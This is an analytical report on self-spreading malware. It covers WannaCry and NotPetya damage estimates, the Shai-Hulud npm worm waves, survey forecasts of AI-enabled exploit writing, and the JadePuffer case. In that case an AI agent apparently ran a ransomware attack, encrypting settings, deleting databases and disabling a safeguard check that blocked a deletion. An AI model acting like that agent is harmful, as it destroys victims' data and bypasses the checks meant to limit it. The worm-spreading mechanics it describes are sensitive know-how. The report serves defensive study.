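Halstead and Righetti's figure of about $1 billion for WannaCry is much weaker. They took an estimate of £6 million for the cost to English hospitals and scaled it up, first to the whole NHS and then to the world. The British health department had estimated the NHS's costs at £92 million, which would produce a far higher total if scaled to the world. They also calculated an upper limit of $4 billion by assuming that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. This happens to match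 the loss that Columbia SIPA gives, but Halstead and Righetti say they have little confidence in any of these figures.

### How much worse they could have been

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes to either worm could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. WannaCry's makers could have left out the domain check, and NotPetya's makers could have had their worm use EternalBlue to spread across the internet, as WannaCry had done a month earlier.

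If WannaCry had kept spreading at its measured doubling time, after eight more hours it would have reached 24 million machines and caused about $210 billion in damage. After 13 hours, it would have infected all of the roughly 400 million computers running older versions of Windows, if none had been patched. Halstead and Righetti consider such totals too high because the worm would have run short of uninfected machines, and people would have disconnected or patched their computers. Damage also rises more slowly than infections, since a company with a tenth of its computers infected may already have had to stop work.

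For NotPetya, they applied Ukraine's claimed loss of 0.5 per cent of GDP to the whole world and got $408 billion. In another calculation, they assumed that the worm destroyed 5 per cent of the world's two billion computers and that each cost $500 to replace. They reported a total of $25 billion, but 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Their final estimate relies more on scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, in which a ransomware worm spreads by email and causes $85 billion to $193 billion in damage.

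The argument that the worms could have been much worse is convincing, even though the $100 billion figure is little more than an informed guess. Deleting WannaCry's domain check would have taken almost no work, and the code for spreading NotPetya across the internet already existed. Halstead and Righetti also discuss a version that attacks a flaw with no patch, but that would have been a bigger change, because somebody would have had to find another flaw as useful as the one behind EternalBlue. They also think a similar worm would spread less easily today. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and security software has since become better at detecting a machine that suddenly scans its network.

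### Whether Russia accepted the wider damage

In 2018, the US government called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate". A commentary in The Cipher Brief quoted this statement but concluded that the attackers had targeted Ukrainian businesses and government agencies and that the attack "spread out of control".

Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that an attacker who wants more speed or more intense effects usually has to give up some control, which might explain why some worms spread further than their makers intended. He compares five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to Russian-sponsored groups. NotPetya took six months to prepare, caused the most widespread damage and had unintended consequences. The later BadRabbit attack took twelve months to prepare and spread in a controlled way, but achieved almost nothing. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule,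 and Healey (2022) disputes Maschmeyer's broader conclusion that such operations are of limited use.

US Department of Justice prosecutors take a harsher view of the GRU's intentions. In the indictment, they accuse the officers of acting "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties" and allege that some of them celebrated after releasing NotPetya. The celebration is weak evidence of their intentions, because it apparently took place the same day, when they may not have known how far the worm had spread.

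The registration numbers are better evidence. Every organization that does business in Ukraine, including foreign companies, has one, so the officers could have known for weeks that some M.E.Doc users belonged to international groups. They could also send commands to individual infected machines. They still delivered NotPetya to the computers that requested an update during those three hours, and had built it to spread through any network those computers were connected to.

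The attackers chose M.E.Doc to spread NotPetya, and the worm did not scan the internet for victims, so Ukraine was likely the main target. The GRU presumably did not want to damage Rosneft, but it must have expected some damage abroad. Its officers most likely accepted this without knowing how large the damage would be.

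## Shai-Hulud: a worm in the npm software registry

Shai-Hulud, a worm named after the giant sandworms in Frank Herbert's Dune novels, appeared in September 2025. It steals passwords and access keys from programmers and spreads through tampered software updates. NotPetya also reached its first victims through a tampered update, to one accounting program, but each computer that Shai-Hulud infects can produce more tampered updates.

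### How a stolen token infects more packages

JavaScript programmers get much of their code from npm, a public registry owned by GitHub. The code comes in packages, most of which depend on other packages. A project lists the packages it needs, and one command downloads them all. Many lists accept any newer version within a range, so projects get fixes without anyone requesting them. Companies also run build servers, which assemble and test their software automatically and may download the packages again each time. A new release can therefore run on thousands of machines before anyone has looked at it.

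A package can contain a script that runs during installation with the same access as the user installing it. Programmers' computers and build servers often hold tokens, long strings that work like passwords for programs. An npm publishing token lets a program release new versions of the token owner's packages.

Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes how Shai-Hulud uses these tokens. Its installation script searches the machine for them and logs in to npm as the victim. It then adds the worm to the victim's other packages and publishes them as new versions. Anyone who installs one of those versions starts the cycle again. The worm spreads only when a package is installed, but developers install packages as part of their normal work, and build servers do it automatically.

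The average number of further packages that one infected package leads to is roughly

R = m × q × k

Here m is the number of machines that install the package before npm removes it, q is the share of those machines with a usable publishing token, and k is the number of new packages each token lets the worm infect. The outbreak grows while R is above one. The operators can cap k, but m and q depend on npm and its users.

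### September 2025

The worm altered its first known package at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September, Charlie Eriksen of the Belgian security firm Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025). Its operators may have got their first token through emails that pretended to be from npm and asked developers to update their login settings. Each copy infected up to 20 of the victim's most popular packages. By 16 September the worm had reached at least 187 packages, some of them from the security company CrowdStrike.

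*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports over 500 compromised packages. But Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so CISA's total probably counts versions.

The worm looked for GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services. It sent them to a web address the operators controlled and also posted them in a public repository (a shared project folder) under the victim's own GitHub account. The web address apparently stopped working because it received too much data, so the operators seem to have underestimated how much their worm would collect. Conficker's first version had also sent one site more traffic than the site could probably have handled.

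Eriksen told Krebs that after the first infection "there was no stopping it", but also that no new packages had been infected in about six hours. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says that the company removed the infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm.

### November 2025

The larger wave began on 24 November. Its operators got in through automated jobs that software projects run on GitHub when an outsider proposes a change. At the analytics company PostHog, one such job ran the outsider's code with access to the company's secrets. Aikido found that the flaw had existed for 74 days.

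Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages in 1,092 versions, with over 20 million weekly downloads in total. The first appeared at 03:16 UTC and the last that Datadog saw appeared at 18:00, less than 15 hours later. According to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), two packages caused over 60 per cent of infections, so the number of packages is a poor guide to the number of victims. Wiz also found that only 23 per cent of infections were on developers' own machines, and most of the others were on build servers.

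The security company Wiz later put the total at more than 12,000 infected machines and 29,000 public repositories. In late December, Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* found that over 90 per cent of the leaked npm tokens no longer worked and that roughly a dozen still did. This implies that at least 120 tokens leaked, or about one for every hundred infected machines, with at most about seven infected packages per token on average. The estimate is rough because some tokens may not have allowed publishing, but it suggests that most infected machines could not spread the worm through npm and that a few accounts with many packages did much of the spreading.

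The operators probably made this version faster on purpose. It could infect up to 100 packages per victim and ran before installation instead of after it. In *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, Eriksen also suggests that they wanted to strike before npm cancelled its old type of token on 9 December. The operators did not choose most of the victims, because the worm spread from anyone who had installed an infected package and held a token.

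Programming errors limited what the attackers gained. Eriksen found that many infected packages contained the worm's starter file but not the worm itself. Wiz found that the file meant for secrets from cloud storage services was always empty, probably because a single failed request cancelled the whole step.

### When the worm deleted files

The November version could also delete everything in the user's home folder, but Datadog's analysis of the code shows that it would do so only if the copy had no working GitHub login, could not find another victim's GitHub token online, and had no npm token. News of this feature made it sound like a more general threat. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Datadog's findings do not show that every infection deleted files.

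Few copies of the worm would have met all three conditions for deleting files as long as other victims' tokens were easy to find. When defenders took down the public repositories and cancelled the tokens, the conditions became easier to meet. The operators wrote the deletion rule, but after release its effect depended partly on what defenders did.

### Secrets that anyone could take

The worm encoded the stolen secrets but did not encrypt them, so anyone who found the repositories could read them, including other copies of the worm. If a copy found no GitHub token on its machine, it searched for one leaked from another victim and posted the new data under that victim's account. A company could therefore have its secrets published from a stranger's account and find nothing unusual in its own GitHub account.

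The operators used GitHub, so they didn't need a server that police could seize, but this also made the stolen secrets available to everyone else. Security Boulevard (2025) reports that 3,760 different stolen secrets still worked when analysts tested them.

This makes it hard to tell who carried out later attacks. An engineer at the software company Trigger.dev installed an infected package on the evening of 24 November. About two hours later, someone began using the engineer's GitHub account and went on to make 669 copies of the company's repositories. The next afternoon, the intruder overwrote 199 branches of code in ten minutes, signing the changes with the name of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Trigger.dev knew of no other victim whose code had been vandalized this way and thought someone might have done it by hand. The intruder could have been one of the worm's operators or somebody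 who had found the engineer's stolen token online. The company's own npm packages were not infected because the engineer's machine had no publishing token on it.

The cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet lost $7 million of its users' money in December through a malicious update to its browser extension. Wiz found the credentials for publishing that extension among the data leaked in November, and Trust Wallet said it had high confidence that the incidents were likely related. The thief used a web domain that referenced Dune, but this doesn't show that the worm's author was the thief, because anyone could have copied the theme by then.

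The worm could register an infected machine as a worker for GitHub's automated jobs, which let the operators run commands on it by posting in a repository's discussion section. Because the repositories used for this were public, outsiders could probably have posted commands too. When Datadog published its analysis, it believed the operators had not yet sent commands this way.

### The 2026 waves

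In April 2026, a group called TeamPCP took credit for a new version of the worm, hidden in a fake release of Bitwarden's password tool. The table lists the main waves, using figures from Datadog, Unit 42, Microsoft and other sources discussed here.

| Start | First or main target | npm packages | Likely operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Various developers | About 190 | Unknown |
| 24 November 2025 | AsyncAPI, PostHog, Postman | 796 | Unknown, perhaps the same as in September |
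| 22 April 2026 | Bitwarden | 1 | TeamPCP |
| 29 April 2026 | SAP | 4 | TeamPCP |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack | 169 | TeamPCP |
| 19 May 2026 | AntV | 323 | Probably TeamPCP |
| 1 June 2026 | Red Hat | At least 32 | Uncertain |
| August 2026 | Keyv, Cacheable and others | 400 to 1,300 | Unknown |

The range for August comes from two counts of packages poisoned by a variant called ChainDrop. Microsoft found more than 400, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives Aikido's count of more than 1,300.

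TeamPCP's versions fixed the worst weakness of the 2025 versions. They encrypted stolen data so that only the holder of a secret key could read it, and they accepted a replacement command server only if its address carried a valid digital signature. Conficker had similarly required signatures on its updates. But the worm still left some GitHub tokens readable because other copies needed to use them.

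The May version also deleted the user's home folder if somebody cancelled a stolen GitHub token, which is a standard step in the clean-up. It checked every 60 seconds for 24 hours whether the token still worked. A victim therefore had to remove the malware before cancelling the token, though an attacker could use the token in the meantime. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a variant from October.

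### TeamPCP and its imitators

On 12 May somebody published the worm's source code on GitHub with the label "A Gift From TeamPCP". OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* says TeamPCP published it, apparently through compromised accounts. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm's Source Code* reports that the code came with detailed instructions and that TeamPCP offered rewards for using it. The group also announced a contest with the criminal forum BreachForums. GitHub removed the repositories, but others had already copied them.

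Jha had published Mirai to make it harder to prove that he wrote it. TeamPCP openly encouraged imitators, whose attacks would also make its own harder to identify. Within days, someone released four malicious packages, including a near-copy of the worm named "chalk-tempalte". TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain* reports that this copy used its own command server and that another package was for a DDoS botnet.

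Before the release, similarities in the code were good evidence of a common operator. For example, the versions from 22 April, 29 April and 11 May all scrambled text with the same custom method. Such evidence became much weaker after 12 May. Unit 42 still attributes the AntV wave of 19 May to TeamPCP, but is unsure about the Red Hat attack in June, whose worm, Miasma, closely resembled the published code. The encryption key built into a copy would be a better clue, because an imitator would have to replace TeamPCP's key to read what the worm stole.

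It is less clear who ran the 2025 waves. OX Security calls TeamPCP the group behind Shai-Hulud, and an article reposted by Blizine (2026) says researchers have long considered it a key culprit. Eriksen treats the two 2025 waves and an August theft from users of the nx programming tool as the work of one attacker. Unit 42 names nobody for 2025, and its detailed code comparisons link only the 2026 versions to each other. Other people could have adapted the earlier worm without a leak by copying it from any infected package that contained the whole worm, although the code was heavily disguised. TeamPCP may well have been responsible from the start, but the published evidence is inconclusive.

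Several versions stop running on computers set to Russian. Like Conficker's check for Ukrainian keyboards, this may reflect where the operators live or whom they want to avoid, but such a check is easy to copy or fake.

### What npm changed

After the September wave, GitHub announced that it would limit npm publishing to three methods. Developers could confirm each release with a second login step, use tokens that expired after seven days, or use "trusted publishing", in which a project's automated job gets short-lived permission and stores no token. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, wanted npm to go further and require a person's approval for every release. This would bring q in the formula above close to zero, because a worm could no longer publish by itself.

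The TanStack attack showed why short-lived publishing permission is not enough. The attackers placed altered files in storage that the project's automated jobs shared. Eight hours later, a legitimate release job loaded the files, which took the publishing permission from the job's memory. The worm then published 84 infected versions in six minutes. Each carried a valid certificate correctly stating that TanStack's own system had built it. The older weakness also remained, and in August ChainDrop was still searching for tokens that could skip the second login step.

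Waiting before installing new releases may help more. Unit 42 recommends a delay of one to three days, because defenders usually find and remove malicious versions within that time. Version 12 of npm's tool has a setting for this. A delay lowers m and does not require anyone to recognize the worm on the machine being protected, which is unreliable. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that an already known version of the worm got past npm's malware scanning in September 2026, after 111 days without a sighting.

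### Stopping the spread and cleaning up

Shai-Hulud depended on a registry and accounts that defenders controlled, so npm could stop new infections through its packages without touching any infected machine. It removed the infected versions, blocked new ones and cancelled tokens. Mirai also had a central point, its loader, but the botnet's operators controlled it.

Infected machines kept creating 100 to 200 new public repositories of stolen data every day for a month after the November outbreak. Wiz traced about 5 per cent of these cases to companies' private copies of npm packages, which the companies had not updated after npm removed the originals. Over 90 per cent came from a single add-on for code editors. The add-on's registry had withdrawn the infected version, 1.0.1, and gone back to 1.0.0, but editors do not replace a newer version with an older one. On 24 December, after Wiz prompted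 them, the add-on's developers released a clean version, 1.1.0, which editors installed automatically. Within five days, infected machines were creating only a handful of new repositories a day.

Owners of cameras and home routers rarely have such an easy remedy. Many of these devices do not update automatically, and their owners may not know that anything is wrong. But restarting a device removes the original Mirai, and changing the password keeps it out. Cleaning a programmer's computer does not make the stolen secrets safe again. By 28 December, companies had cancelled over 95 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens but only about half of the cloud credentials, and hundreds of long-lived cloud keys still worked.

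Some software companies also reinfected themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases from the incident response firm Sygnia in which victims had published infected packages and also used them internally. When such a company restored a clean system, the system could reinstall the worm from those packages. Sygnia advises these companies to rebuild their entire software production process from sources they know to be clean.

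## Why organised criminals rarely release worms, and who would

TeamPCP released several versions of Shai-Hulud and then invited strangers to make their own. Established criminal gangs have mostly been more careful. Halstead and Righetti found no case in which a gang launched a worm designed to damage as many computers as possible, although lone hackers released worms regularly until about 2005. Gangs may avoid worms because they want to keep control of their attacks. But they may also have lacked the means to build a destructive worm, and AI could quickly provide those means.

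### How the GovAI study worked

Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a non-profit that researches how to govern advanced AI. They asked how much more economic damage worms would do if AI helped more people write "elite exploits". Such an exploit remotely runs the attacker's code with at least administrator rights, needs no action by the user, and works against more than ten million systems. EternalBlue, the NSA exploit that WannaCry used, met all these conditions.

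The study covers only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines, so it excludes worms that build botnets, such as Conficker. It also excludes worms that rewrite themselves after release. Its estimates don't cover AI worms like the laboratory prototype described in Scientific American, which does not depend on a single weakness.

Halstead and Righetti sorted attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, c is the probability that a randomly chosen member could build and launch a data-damaging worm within a year, and w is the probability that at least one member would be willing to. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

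P = 1 − (1 − c₁w₁)(1 − c₂w₂)(1 − c₃w₃)(1 − c₄w₄)(1 − c₅w₅)

Multiplying P by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage from the first major worm. The model covers only the first attack because the authors could not predict whether it would lead to better defences or to imitators.

They made their own estimates and ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, some cybersecurity experts and the others forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments, and paid participants an average of about $700. Eight experts and 13 forecasters answered in the summer of 2025. The figures on willingness come from a second round that winter, which only four experts answered, so one different answer could have moved the experts' median a long way.

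Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the authors' own estimates, and they had no chance to discuss their answers. Halstead and Righetti advise readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### The worms of 1998 to 2005

Halstead and Righetti based their history on insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of cyberattacks that reportedly caused more than $800 million in damage. The list includes 17 worms. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, followed by Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

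Halstead and Righetti conclude that hobbyists and lone professionals launched most of the early worms. They are confident of this for only three of the 13 (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser). They put a question mark beside another five and do not know who launched four more. The remaining worm, Yaha, came from a group of Indian hackers retaliating against Pakistani hackers. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the five uncertain cases.

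The creators of ILOVEYOU and Sasser apparently wanted to prove their skill, and Melissa's creator said the damage was an accident. Only two of the 13 early worms, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, were built to destroy data, so there are few examples of lone attackers releasing the kind of worm the study is about.

The damage figures are unreliable. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer used the higher figure, because he wanted to show that even on high estimates, cyber risk is smaller than many people claim. Many of the largest early figures came from Mi2g, a security firm that did not publish its method. Its data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organizations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found 1.6-fold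 growth.

Halstead and Righetti still think the decline is real, partly because they see no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time. But their own criticism of Mi2g gives some reason to think it did. If the worst exaggeration came before 2005, some early worms may have passed the $800 million threshold only because of it.

Counts of infected machines are better evidence, and they support a decline in worms that attack Windows computers and email, but they don't show that worms in general became rare. Mirai and its variants reached 600,000 devices at their peak, more than Code Red or Slammer, but are not on the list. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) calls self-spreading malware a routine part of the threat landscape, and the Shai-Hulud waves fit that description.

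### Better defences and scarce exploits

Most early worms spread by email. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that soon caught over 90 per cent of spam, and began issuing patches on a regular schedule in response to worms. A year later it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with current patches from 5 to 90 per cent.

Writing malware also became more work. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues, who estimated that the average program took about one person-month to write in 2000 and ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU had taken about two person-weeks.

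With email largely closed to worms, an attacker who wanted to spread one quickly needed an exploit that worked without the user's help. NSA staff reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and Halstead and Righetti argue that prices would collapse if the many thousands of lone hackers could write such exploits. Newer systems also isolate programs from each other, so an attacker may now need to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone.

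Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to sort 287 flaws that attackers had exploited before a patch existed. The model identified nine elite exploits since 2020, five of them from 2025. Governments and spyware companies had developed or used all nine, and none came from a lone hacker. Nobody outside the project has checked this analysis, and attackers may have kept other exploits secret.

The 2017 leak of the NSA's exploits is stronger evidence that a lack of exploits was the main obstacle. No worm since Conficker had made Johansmeyer's list, but WannaCry and NotPetya appeared within eleven weeks of the leak.

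### What a gang gains and risks

A worm can reach far more victims than a gang could attack one at a time, and each might pay, but it also attracts more attention from the police. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, yet it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after their ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. DarkSide had not even used a worm. Another ransomware gang, BlackMatter, says it avoids some sectors so as not to attract this kind of attention.

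A worm may also infect computers in the country that shelters the criminals behind it, which would give that country a reason to stop tolerating them. This may be why the operators of Conficker and Shai-Hulud made some versions avoid Ukrainian or Russian computers.

The third disadvantage is the work of collecting ransoms. Ransomware gangs often bargain with each victim at length, so thousands of small victims take much more time than a few rich ones. A gang could avoid this work by charging everyone the same price, but the price would have to be low enough for small victims to afford. WannaCry charged fixed amounts and made only about $1.09 per infected machine, even by Halstead and Righetti's figure of $250,000 for its income.

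North Korea has made far more from targeted theft than from WannaCry. Its hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025. It has not released another worm on WannaCry's scale, though this may also be because it lacked a suitable exploit.

Some experts question whether ransomware gangs would want to launch many more attacks, even ordinary ones, given the risk of being noticed. They raised this at a workshop on how AI might help experienced ransomware teams, summarized in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Participants thought that AI could allow more attacks by taking over the slowest technical work.

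Many lone attackers have different incentives from gangs. Someone who wants to show off or make a political point may welcome the attention a gang tries to avoid, and has no ransom business to protect. He still risks prison, but that risk did not deter the people behind Melissa or Sasser.

### Who would be willing

The table gives the estimated chance that at least one member of each class would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if able to. The survey figures are medians, and the numbers of attackers are rough estimates based on the survey.

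| Class | Number of attackers | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about 10 experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

It would be easy to misread the first row as meaning that 99 per cent of hobbyists would release a worm. If a class has n members who decide independently, and each is willing with probability p, then

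w = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a million hobbyists, w reaches 99 per cent when only one in about 217,000 is willing.

The same formula explains some of the disagreement about experienced teams. If there are 300 of them, the authors' 4 per cent means that about one team in 7,300 is willing. The experts' 60 per cent means one in 330, and the forecasters' 90 per cent means one in 130. All three groups could therefore agree that more than 99 per cent of teams would refuse, but their highest and lowest estimates of the chance that any single team is willing would still differ by a factor of more than 50. There is little historical evidence to settle the disagreement.

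The class also includes terrorist groups and industrial spies as well as criminal gangs. Halstead and Righetti think terrorists might release a destructive worm regardless of the legal consequences, but they gave a lot of weight to the fact that no such group has done so. Respondents, who had not seen the authors' reasoning, may have given that fact less weight. Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in their own 4 per cent figure and now think the number of attackers should have been a separate part of the model.

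Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 4 per cent is weak evidence about whether gangs are more cautious than lone attackers. They calculated that if teams had the same mix of motives as lone attackers, the figure would still fall to between 2 and 17 per cent simply because there are fewer teams, and their estimate is within that range.

### If AI supplied the exploits

Survey respondents also considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of lone professionals to write elite exploits within three months, and anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41 per cent, about 3.5 times the figure without such AI. The median forecaster's estimate tripled to 15 per cent.

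Experts' estimates of total damage for the year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and forecasters' estimates rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausibly high, since damage from the 2017 worms averages only about $1 billion a year over the period from 2009 to 2025. Their own model gives an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

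The authors' median estimates for lone professionals show how much depends on what else the AI can do. They think 0.1 per cent of these people can write an elite exploit and 8 per cent could do the rest of the work on a worm. With an 85 per cent chance that somebody is willing, the yearly chance of an attack from this class is

0.001 × 0.08 × 0.85 ≈ 0.007 per cent

Raising the first number to 25 per cent brings the result to 1.7 per cent. If the AI could also do the rest of the work, the result would be 21 per cent. The authors think an AI that is good at exploits would probably help with the worm too, because both tasks depend on general programming ability.

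Respondents thought lone hackers would be especially dangerous in this scenario because there are many of them and they show less restraint than states. They also thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage by accident. They expected safeguards on AI models to hinder mainly these less skilled attackers, because more sophisticated ones could get around the safeguards.

AI would also help defenders find flaws and write patches sooner. But users would still take time to install them, so Halstead and Righetti expect a new model with these abilities to increase the risk for the first weeks or months after its release. They are unsure about the longer term.

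Respondents did not expect AI to reach this level soon. The report's summary gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for forecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. They all answered before April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic presented its Claude Mythos model. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws, compared with two from an earlier Claude model in several hundred attempts. It also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first 31 minutes after the patch came out.

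None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed met every condition for an elite exploit. For example, one took full control of FreeBSD servers without any user action, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to qualify. Anthropic also did not release Mythos to the public without safeguards. Even so, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would reach their threshold, and they write that the forecasts "now appear conservative".

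Some AI worms may not need elite exploits. Mirai infected smart devices by logging in with factory passwords. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI worms could soon spread across such devices. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, reports that small models could be capable of such attacks within months. eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) places the warning in a series of similar studies.

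### Caution or lack of means

The 2017 leak comes closest to a test of whether gangs were cautious or merely lacked exploits, because it gave everyone EternalBlue for free. No gang used it for a worm on the scale of WannaCry, but this is weak evidence of caution because building one would have been difficult and the opportunity was short. Halstead and Righetti assume that a destructive worm using EternalBlue would have worked for only about three months before most computers had the patch. They also estimate that an experienced team with the exploit had only a 33 per cent chance of being able to build such a worm within a year, and the experts' median estimate was 5 per cent.

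Another worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven of the leaked NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two, but did nothing destructive. Its developer shut it down within a few weeks, after the press had noticed it. The developer evidently had the skill to build a worm but did not want the attention, though nobody knows whether the developer was a criminal or worked alone.

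Before 2009, some gangs very likely had the means to launch a destructive worm, according to Halstead and Righetti. They used worms to build botnets instead. The group behind Storm Worm, for example, charged for DDoS attacks. This shows that the gangs preferred working machines they could use, but they might still have destroyed data if they had seen a way to profit from it. Collecting ransoms from thousands of strangers was much harder before Bitcoin appeared in 2009.

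Later criminals released worms when they did not need an elite exploit, as with Mirai and Shai-Hulud. TeamPCP took care to keep the stolen data and control of its worm to itself, but let the worm spread through any account it could reach. TeamPCP apparently cared much more about who got the stolen data than about how far the worm spread.

Lone attackers probably release fewer worms now mainly because they lack the means, since so many were willing to release them before defences improved. Gangs may also hold back because they fear the police and earn more from targeted attacks, but the small number of worms does not show how much each reason matters. A gang may become less cautious if worms start to earn more than its existing attacks.

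## AI agents acting without close supervision in 2026

In 2026, some criminals began to leave much of the technical work of an attack to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can take many steps without a person approving each one. Software called a harness runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, which the model uses to write the next command.

An agent's operator sets a goal but doesn't know in advance which commands the agent will run, so it can be hard to tell from the damage what the operator wanted. An agent that encrypts a company's database on instruction is obeying a harmful order, and its operator is still in control. If it throws away the key needed to collect a ransom, it has made a costly mistake. If it breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, it is pursuing something its operator did not ask for.

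### What JadePuffer's agent did

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer. The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source program for building applications with language models (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). A known flaw let anyone on the internet run code on a Langflow server without logging in.

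The agent first searched the server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to cloud and AI services. It copied Langflow's database, tried default passwords on other services in the internal network, and set up a task that contacted JadePuffer's server every 30 minutes.

Its main target was a different server, which held a company's working databases and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to the database system with an administrator's password whose origin Clark could not determine. It encrypted all 1,342 settings in Nacos, deleted the originals, and left a ransom note with a bitcoin address and an email address. Then it began deleting whole databases. According to a comment in its code, these were "High-ROI" and their data was already backed up on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

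None of the techniques were new, and one of the flaws in Nacos had been public since 2021. Sysdig counted more than 600 separate pieces of code that the agent sent during the operation.

### The evidence that no person steered it

The best evidence that no person was directing the agent is how quickly it corrected its mistakes. At 19:34:36 UTC, it failed to log in to Nacos with an administrator account it had just created. Thirty-one seconds later, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account, computed the stored password differently and created the account again. The next login worked. A person could have repeated a command in that time, but probably could not have found the cause and written the fix. Later, the agent tried to delete a database and failed because other data depended on it. Its next command switched off the check that had prevented the deletion.

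The agent's code also contained long comments explaining why it chose each target. Human attackers rarely annotate commands they will use only once, while language models do so by default. The comments alone would show only that a model wrote the code, since a person could still have decided when to run it.

Clark adds that the agent read planted text and acted on it in a way that required understanding it, which rules out an ordinary scanning program but not a person. He also mentions a file saved "inside the jail", so the Langflow server was probably a decoy run by Sysdig. That would explain how the company captured so much of the agent's code.

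Clark's last piece of evidence is the bitcoin address in the ransom note. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions, and somebody immediately moved every deposit elsewhere. Clark can't tell whether JadePuffer owned the wallet or a stranger was collecting misdirected payments, so the address is weak evidence that the agent acted alone.

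There is strong evidence that a model wrote and corrected the commands, but less evidence about who made the larger decisions. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and pointed the operation at its target. The agent had not found the database password on the victim's systems, so somebody had probably stolen it earlier. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* uses these statements to correct reports that the attack ran "without any human oversight".

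Nobody has publicly identified JadePuffer or the model behind the agent. CyberScoop reported that several models had taken part and mentioned keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark later told TechCrunch that the keys were just part of what the agent stole, according to Сизов (2026) in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*.

The whole account also depends on one company, Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks and benefits from being the first to find one. Brandefense (2026), in an analysis updated in October, notes that no government agency or independent authority had confirmed the account. Sysdig published much of the code with exact times, so outsiders can check its reasoning, but they can't check whether its records are complete.

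### Whether paying would have helped the victim

The agent generated a random encryption key and printed it once, but did not save it or send it to JadePuffer's server. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying.

He may be overlooking that the printed key could have survived in the agent's own log, since the agent corrected its errors by reading the output of its commands. JadePuffer would have had to keep that log and know to look there. Even then, the key would have restored only the encrypted settings. To restore the databases that the agent deleted, JadePuffer would have needed the backup mentioned in the agent's comment, which may never have existed.

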